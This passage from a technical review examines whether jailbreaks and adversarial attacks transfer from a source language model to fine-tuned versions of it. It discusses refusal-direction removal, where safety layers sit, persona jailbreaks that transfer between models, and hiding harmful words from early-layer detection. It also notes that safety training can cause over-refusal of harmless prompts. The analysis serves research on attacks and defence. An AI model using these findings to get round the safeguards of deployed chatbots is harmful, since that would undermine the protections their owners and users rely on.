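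These runs were brief, with 30,000 to 40,000 examples and learning rates between 0.00000002 and 0.0000002, at most one-fiftieth of the rate Harada and colleagues used. Much heavier training produces a different curve. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) fully fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base to reason in six languages, using about 10 billion tokens for each. The weights changed by a comparable amount in all 36 blocks, including the lowest.

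The direction of the change varied with depth. Lasbordes and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the weight changes for each pair of languages averaged about 0.6 in blocks 13–22 and was low at both ends of the network. Learning to reason evidently requires similar changes in the middle blocks whatever the language, while the changes near the input and output are specific to each language.

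Even so, the French model did not depend much on its own low blocks. When Lasbordes and colleagues replaced its lowest ten blocks with the English model's, it still reasoned in French almost 100% of the time. French is well represented in the source model's pretraining, so the same swap might do more harm in a language such as Tibetan.

### LoRA: frozen weights and changed layers

Many owners use LoRA instead of full fine-tuning, and it is easy to assume that their low layers stay unchanged because the original weights are frozen. But a LoRA layer adds the product of two small trained matrices to the original matrix, so the weights that act on the input are

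W′ = W + (α/r)BA

where r is the rank (the shared dimension of the small matrices) and α is a fixed scale. B here is a trained LoRA matrix, unrelated to the first layer in the image example. For a matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 and a rank of 16, the two small matrices hold only 0.4% as many numbers as W, but their product can change all 67 million entries.

Which layers LoRA changes depends first on where the owner puts these additions, called adapters. A layer without one keeps its original weights exactly. The input embeddings often have none, so LoRA can guarantee that they stay unchanged, which full fine-tuning can't. The method in *Not All Layers Need Tuning* (2026), designed for robot-control models, varies the rank across regions of the network and freezes some regions entirely. Two LoRA models from the same source can therefore differ in which low layers they preserve.

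A rank-16 adapter affects at most 16 independent input directions, and inputs perpendicular to all of them pass through as before. Along its strongest direction, however, the adapter's change has at least a quarter of its total Frobenius norm, compared with about one forty-fifth for a random change of the same norm spread over the whole matrix. LoRA can easily produce the uuᵀ that erased a layer's usual response, because that matrix has rank 1.

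In the image experiments of *Downstream Transfer Attack*, Ban and Dong's noise worked better against LoRA models than against fully fine-tuned ones, which suggests that LoRA often preserves more of the source model. The next case shows why we can't assume the same for language models.

### Reciting memorised books

In *Memorization*, Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025) studied how well Llama models reproduce books from their training data. Given a 500-token passage from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, the base model of Llama 3.1 70B continues the book almost word for word, but the instruction-tuned version does not. Ma and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune the instruction-tuned version on up to 1,000 passages from 43 other books, each followed by its true continuation. As few as 500 passages brought the extraction rate for *Alice* back to around 90%. Since *Alice* was not among the 43 books,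 the training must have restored access to text the model had already memorized.

The adapters covered all 560 attention and MLP matrices in the model's 80 blocks. Ma and colleagues reconstructed the full change to each matrix and divided every entry by the corresponding original weight. About 14% of the weights had changed by more than 1%, and about 0.15% by more than 100%. The large relative changes were concentrated in the earliest blocks, where they were about seven times as common among attention weights as among MLP weights.

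Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sparse and highly localised update. The overall figures have a simpler explanation. Suppose the weights and their changes are independent, both follow bell curves centred on zero, and a typical change is 0.23% the size of a typical weight. About 14% of weights would then change by more than 1%, and 0.15% by more than 100%, which matches their results. Most of the weights that changed by more than 100% would have started very close to zero.

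This objection doesn't remove the pattern by depth. Under the same assumptions, a block has a higher share of large relative changes when its typical change is larger compared with its typical weight, so the early blocks did change more in proportion to their weights. Either their updates were larger or their original weights were smaller, and the ratios alone can't show which.

The researchers also did not restore the early blocks to see whether recitation stopped, so their claim that these blocks play a central role is still a hypothesis. It is plausible, because recognising a long exact passage depends on matching particular tokens and their order, which attention in the low blocks could help with. They did not run full fine-tuning on the same passages either, so the concentration could come from the task or from LoRA. Their learning rate, 0.0002, was also 20 times the one that Harada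 and colleagues used for full fine-tuning.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems at first to preserve far more of the source model than supervised fine-tuning does. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after training and found that reinforcement learning left 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The paper counts DPO, which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, as reinforcement learning.

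Reinforcement learning leaves much of each block intact, whether the block is low or high. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined layer by layer, every block had a similar share of changed weights, although the normalisation parameters hardly changed. Wu and colleagues also found that changes were spread evenly across the blocks of 7-billion-parameter models, with fewer in the embeddings and output matrix.

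Some of the apparent stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with two or three significant digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight must move about 0.00006 before its stored value changes. If each training step moves the weight by 0.000001, the stored value changes after about 60 steps in the same direction. Training software often keeps a more precise copy in which these small changes add up. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) reports that in one such run, over 99.4% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next.

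In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format. Mukherjee and colleagues had treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, which is too lenient for very small weights. With the corrected test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from a model trained for over 3,000 steps on varied tasks. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared.

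An attacker can ignore a change lost in rounding, though, provided that the private product also runs in bfloat16. The product uses the stored weights, so a slight change in a more precise copy doesn't affect the attack.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to training on text that the model would be likely to write. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers left 91% of weights unchanged in one run, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. These runs differ in source model and perhaps in learning rate, so the comparison is only suggestive. The explanation is also incomplete, because familiar text produces small gradients but Adam largely evens out gradient size. Low learning rates and gradients whose signs cancel probably account for part of the result.

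Zhu and colleagues also compared each matrix's *principal directions*, the ones it amplifies most, because a count of unchanged weights doesn't show how the remaining changes affect a layer. Reinforcement learning barely rotated these directions in any layer, while supervised fine-tuning rotated them substantially more. One comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B with similar math scores, so better performance doesn't explain the difference. They saw the same pattern in models trained on human preferences and in models trained to use tools. These rotation results are more relevant to an attack than the sparsity figure, because Ban and Dong's noise relies on directions that the first layer amplifies strongly.

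Not every block has to change, even though the changes are spread evenly. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports that, in models that reason about images, freezing the early layers during reinforcement learning gave better results than training all the layers, while freezing the late layers made them substantially worse. *Reinforcement Learning for VLAs Requires Updating Only a Single Layer* (2026) covers robot-control models that combine a language model with a separate network for movement. Training only one layer of the movement network matched training the whole system on five tasks, and it leaves all of the language model's source weights unchanged, including those in the low layers.

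### Instruction tuning in a familiar language

Fine-tuning an English chat model on English support transcripts introduces few unfamiliar tokens. The model mainly has to learn what to answer and in what style. If unfamiliar input is what changes the low layers, the embeddings should hardly change, and the lowest blocks should change less than those near the output. The OLMo 2 results and the mathematics models that Bandarkar and colleagues trained fit this prediction.

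The prediction that low blocks change less than high ones holds only for fairly light training. Lasbordes and colleagues trained a model to reason in English, which its source model already knew well, yet 10 billion tokens of training changed its low blocks about as much as its high ones. Their study differs from Zhao and colleagues' in the source model and the data as well as the amount of training, so the amount of training may not be the only reason for the different results. Fine-tuning one model on growing amounts of the same English data, and measuring every block at each stage, would show whether more training is enough to produce this effect.

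Layer consistency should be weakest in a model adapted to a language that its source model was barely trained on, especially if the owner also added new tokens. An attacker who knows only which source model a product uses can't tell whether the model was adapted this way, but the language the product uses with customers is a useful clue.

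## Whether stable low layers would carry an attack over

A company can keep a chat model's lowest blocks unchanged during fine-tuning by freezing them. This would be the ideal condition for Ban and Dong's first-layer attack. But someone attacking a language model can only use text and usually needs a particular kind of answer, not just a mistake.

### Pixels and tokens

Image noise can take any pattern within the size limit, so an attacker can push every image slightly along the direction that the first layer amplifies most. Text doesn't allow this. Replacing token a with token b changes the first block's input at that position by

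E_b − E_a

where E_a and E_b are the two tokens' rows in the embedding table. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so each token has 31,999 possible replacements, with nothing in between.

Llama 2's vocabulary covers few of the directions in its 4,096-dimensional embedding space. If its token embeddings pointed in random directions, the token closest to any given direction would typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.065 with it. Elhage and colleagues found that real embeddings concentrate in fewer dimensions, so some directions have closer matches and others have almost none. A token with an unusually long embedding gives the attacker little advantage, because most current models rescale each vector before the first block uses it.

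The order of the text also matters, because tokens receive no information from later ones. Words added after a request therefore leave the activations of the request's own tokens unchanged in every layer. Words added before it can change those activations, but only through attention, which mixes information from all the earlier tokens. Image noise, by contrast, alters the whole picture directly.

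All of this makes an attack on the low layers harder to build, but no less likely to transfer. Two models with identical embeddings and lowest blocks produce the same low-level activations from the same tokens.

Fixed tokens may even help an attack transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* proposes that attacks transfer readily when they act on an input space that the models share, such as text, while attacks on representations transfer only if the models' internal geometries match. The paper puts image attacks on vision-language models in the second group, because each such model converts images into vectors with its own projector. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, studied more than 40 of these models and found transferable image jailbreaks extremely difficult to obtain, so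 being able to adjust pixels continuously is evidently not enough for transfer. But a fine-tuned model's internal geometry should be much closer to its source's than to an unrelated model's, so the same explanation predicts that attacks on representations are more likely to transfer within a model family.

### A wrong label and a useful answer

A classifier that guesses at random among ten equally common categories is wrong 90% of the time. An attacker who wants any wrong label can therefore succeed by destroying the information in the early layers, largely regardless of how the later layers process what is left.

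Early attacks on text models had similar goals, such as making a model misjudge the sentiment of a review. Liu, He and colleagues describe in *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* how attention later shifted to making models produce unsafe text. Tan and colleagues cite a study in which adversarial text did transfer from a pretrained model to its fine-tuned versions despite fixed tokens, but that study used classification tasks.

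Getting a harmful answer from a chat model is harder than making a classifier err. Suppose a fault in the low layers scrambles a question about removing red wine from a wool carpet so badly that the later layers can't recover its meaning. A model that labels messages as questions or complaints would then be wrong about half the time, while one that gives cleaning instructions would probably ask what the message means or write about something else. If the fault scrambles a harmful request, the model may likewise fail to refuse, but it also can't give the help requested. For the attack to succeed, the rest of the network must still interpret the request correctly, recall the relevant facts and write them out over hundreds of tokens. If damage left each word of a 200-word answer with an independent 99% chance of being suitable, the whole answer would be free of errors only 13% of the time.

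An attack on the low layers could look effective when it only garbles the output, if the judge counts any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) report that weaker judges often do this, which greatly overstates transfer. They instead score each reply from 0 to 1 and give an irrelevant reply the same 0 as a safe one.

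Liu, He and colleagues offer some evidence that successful attacks preserve the meaning of a request. They altered harmful requests in several ways and measured how far the hidden states moved, using the cosine distance averaged over all layers. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the alterations they call highly effective left the hidden states about 0.09 from those of the original request and about 0.22 from those of a similar harmless one. A more disruptive kind left them 0.47 from the harmful request and 0.67 from the harmless one. They write that this disruption sometimes gets past a model's safeguards by confusing the model, but that it lacks precision. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2026) also found that effective jailbreaks noticeably weaken the internal signal that marks a prompt as harmful, which is a more selective change than Ban and Dong's attack makes.

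This may be why Ban and Dong's method reached an average success rate of only 11% at best when Tan and colleagues adapted it to language models. They counted an attack as successful only if it worked on both the source model and the fine-tuned one, so the low rate could be due to attacks failing on the source model itself, and it doesn't show whether fine-tuning had changed the low layers.

The logic of the image attack fits some uses of language models better than others. A company may use a language model to filter spam or sort customer messages, and any wrong label could help an attacker. Someone who only wants to make a chatbot useless doesn't need it to give coherent answers. In both cases, stable low layers could make the model easier to attack, although the attacker would still have to work with tokens rather than pixels.

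### Where refusal arises in the network

If refusal depends mainly on a model's middle layers, an attacker has less reason to target the lowest ones. *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a small group of neighbouring layers in the middle of a chat model is crucial for telling malicious requests from normal ones.

The study fed 100 harmful and 100 ordinary questions to four chat models and recorded each layer's output at the last token. It then compared the cosine similarity of outputs for pairs of ordinary questions with that for pairs of one ordinary and one harmful question. The two kinds of pair were about equally similar in the first few layers. A gap opened in the middle layers and levelled off in higher ones.

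To find the exact boundaries, the researchers used a side effect of safety training: chat models sometimes refuse harmless questions that contain an alarming word, such as how to kill a Python process. The researchers multiplied the weights of a range of layers by a constant, counted refusals on 731 questions of this kind, and adjusted the range until the effect was strongest. Baek's seminar slides on the study list the results as layers 6–12 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6–14 in Llama-2-7b-chat, 6–11 in Gemma-2b-it and 11–15 in Phi-3-mini. They also report that the raw base models did not show the same pattern, which suggests that it comes from safety training. (Phi-3's base model was not public.)

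A replication supports the general pattern but not the exact boundaries. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, repeated the comparison with nine new sets of harmful questions and found the same three phases at nearly the same depths each time. When they tried to locate the upper boundary, however, they could not reproduce the original refusal counts, and the result varied with the set of questions. In Llama 2, the peaks fell at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29, above the published limit of 14. *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered* (2026) also found safety signals in several layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Features in layer 11 responded more to harmful intent and deception, and those in layer 15 to broader policy violations.

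*Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention* (2025) repeats the comparison with different prompts and concludes that the lower layers process malicious and normal queries identically. These comparisons don't establish that, because they all use the last token, and chat software usually ends every request with the same marker. In the lowest layers, the vector at that position still consists largely of the marker's embedding, so any two requests will look alike there. Information about harm could already be present at other positions, or in a component of the vector too small to affect the cosine similarity much.

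Liu, He and colleagues found such information with a more sensitive test. They trained a small classifier on each layer's last-token activations to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. In Qwen3-4B, the classifiers did poorly on the embeddings but well from the first block onward, and they became more reliable with depth. The harmful training examples described explicit images and the harmless ones described scenes at home. The classifiers may therefore have learned to detect sexual vocabulary, which the low layers could easily pass on without using it in any decision.

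Intervening on a model's activations gives better evidence about what the model uses. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) fully fine-tuned the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse harmful requests, using three training methods for each. For 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, they swapped activations between the two prompts one layer at a time and measured the effect on refusal. The effect peaked in the late layers for every model and training method, though it was already positive at the first layer in all but one of the fine-tuned models.

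A swap at a late block also carries over what earlier blocks computed, so the late peak doesn't mean that the late blocks alone determine whether the model refuses. In Llama-3.1-8B, the effect under two of the methods fell to its lowest point at layer 12 before rising again, and Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the early layers detect harmful words while later ones carry out the refusal. If so, refusal depends on what the low layers detect. An attack there could work by hiding the harmful words from detection, but it would have to leave the rest of the request readable.

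### How training changes the refusal direction

Attacking the middle and upper layers is useful only if fine-tuning preserves what the attack exploits. Much of the relevant research concerns the *refusal direction*, which researchers find by subtracting a model's average activation on harmless prompts from its average on harmful ones. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) argue in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that this one direction controls refusal in chat models. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones.

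In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether the direction survives the training that turns a base model into a chat model. They extracted it from the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, from Meta's Instruct version, and from another team's supervised fine-tuned (SFT) version of the same base. They then applied each direction to the Instruct model and counted refusals on 100 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

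| Direction taken from | Harmless prompts refused after adding it | Harmful prompts refused after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| No change to the model | 0% | 98% |
| Base model | 8% | 95% |
| SFT model | 98% | 36% |
| Instruct model itself | 100% | 1% |

Du and colleagues conclude that post-training changes the refusal direction. But the direction that separates true statements from false ones stayed very similar and worked equally well in all three models, so fine-tuning can preserve one feature while replacing another in the same network.

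The base model's direction still made the SFT model refuse 85% of harmless prompts. An attacker would be more interested in the SFT model's direction, which worked well on the Instruct model. Two teams had separately trained these models to refuse, starting from the same base model, and the results were similar enough for one model's direction to control much of the other's behaviour.

One explanation is that both teams' training used a feature already in the base model. Arditi and colleagues found that base models' activations align with the chat model's refusal direction on harmful prompts but not on harmless ones. They conclude that safety training repurposes an existing feature. This can be true even if the base model's own direction is very different from the chat model's. Suppose the base model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by (10, 1), where the first number reflects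 topic and the second reflects harm, and the chat model's refusal direction is (0, 1). The cosine between the two is 0.10, but the base model still separates the prompts along the chat model's direction.

Most customers who want a chatbot will start from a chat model, so changes after that point matter more to them. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) examined successive releases of the OLMo model. By the study's method, the base model had no working refusal direction. One was present after supervised fine-tuning, and it stayed closely aligned with the final model's direction through the later stages, including preference training and reinforcement learning.

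That is encouraging for an attacker, but those later stages were part of the developer's effort to build a safe assistant. A customer's fine-tuning on program code may contain no refusals. Nguyen and colleagues also found that three training methods, applied to the same base model, each produced a different refusal direction. The direction from training on written-out reasoning differed most from the other two. A customer who retrains refusal in a new way could therefore change the feature that an attack depends on, even with the lowest blocks frozen.

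### Evidence that weaknesses carry over

Fine-tuned language models still inherit weaknesses despite these differences between images and text. Tan and colleagues found that adversarial prompts transfer best to a fine-tuned model when they come from its own source model. They also found signals inside the source model that predict which prompts will transfer, and these signals are clearer in its deeper layers.

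Angell and colleagues provide broader evidence in a study later titled *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. They compared 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on 33 published kinds of jailbreak. They asked whether attacks transfer better between models that represent harmless prompts similarly.

To measure similarity, they gave each model 10,000 harmless prompts and found each prompt's 100 nearest neighbours in the model's representation space. The score for two models is the number of neighbour pairs they share, divided by the number found in either. If the models agree on 50 of each prompt's 100 neighbours, the score is 50/150, or 0.33. The score has the same main weaknesses as CKA: rotation does not change it, and a single direction with very large variance can dominate it.

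The more similar two models were, the better an attack's strength against one predicted its success against the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. This relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Jailbreaks that give the model a persona transferred far more often than those written in cipher. Persona attacks use ordinary language, which all these models represent, whereas a cipher attack depends on a particular model's ability to decode it.

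Models in the same family share training data and methods as well as representations, so the correlation could have another cause. To test this, Angell and colleagues made models from different families more alike. In each of three pairs, they trained one model to imitate the other's answers to harmless requests. In the pair with the largest gain, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, meaning the two models shared about 59 of each prompt's 100 neighbours instead of about 44. Jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model then succeeded more often against the model it had imitated, although the imitating model was never trained on the other's answers to harmful requests.

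This is strong evidence that imitation on harmless text increases transfer, but weaker evidence that representations are the reason, because imitation also changes a model's style, knowledge and word choice. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest this is because they measured similarity at only one layer, while transfer depends on the whole model.

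None of the three pairs was a source model and a private model made from it. Still, if similarity on harmless prompts helps attacks transfer, a source model and its lightly fine-tuned version should be among the pairs most vulnerable to such attacks.

### Inheritance and the layers responsible

The evidence that a fine-tuned model inherits its source's weaknesses is much stronger than the evidence that the low-level layers carry them. Angell and colleagues measured similarity 80% of the way up each network, or around block 25 of a 32-block model, because similarity at that depth predicted transfer best. Tan and colleagues' clearer signals in the deeper layers also suggest that those layers matter more, as does most of the research on refusal.

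These findings don't rule out the low layers, since a signal could originate near the input and become easier to read higher up. The low layers could also matter without containing the weakness. If the weakness lies in block 15, an attack can reach it in the fine-tuned model only if the blocks below still deliver roughly the same input, so stable low layers would help the attack carry over.

Researchers could distinguish between the two claims by restoring layers. They would collect attacks that work on a source model but fail on its fine-tuned version, then put the source's original layers back a few at a time and count how many attacks work again. If the weakness lies in the lowest blocks, restoring them should make more attacks work again than restoring an equal number of middle blocks. They would also have to check that the mixed model still answers ordinary questions well. To avoid mixing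 layers from two models, they could instead fine-tune the same source twice on the same data, once with the lowest blocks frozen and once with the middle blocks frozen, and compare how many of the attacks that work on the source also work on each fine-tuned model.
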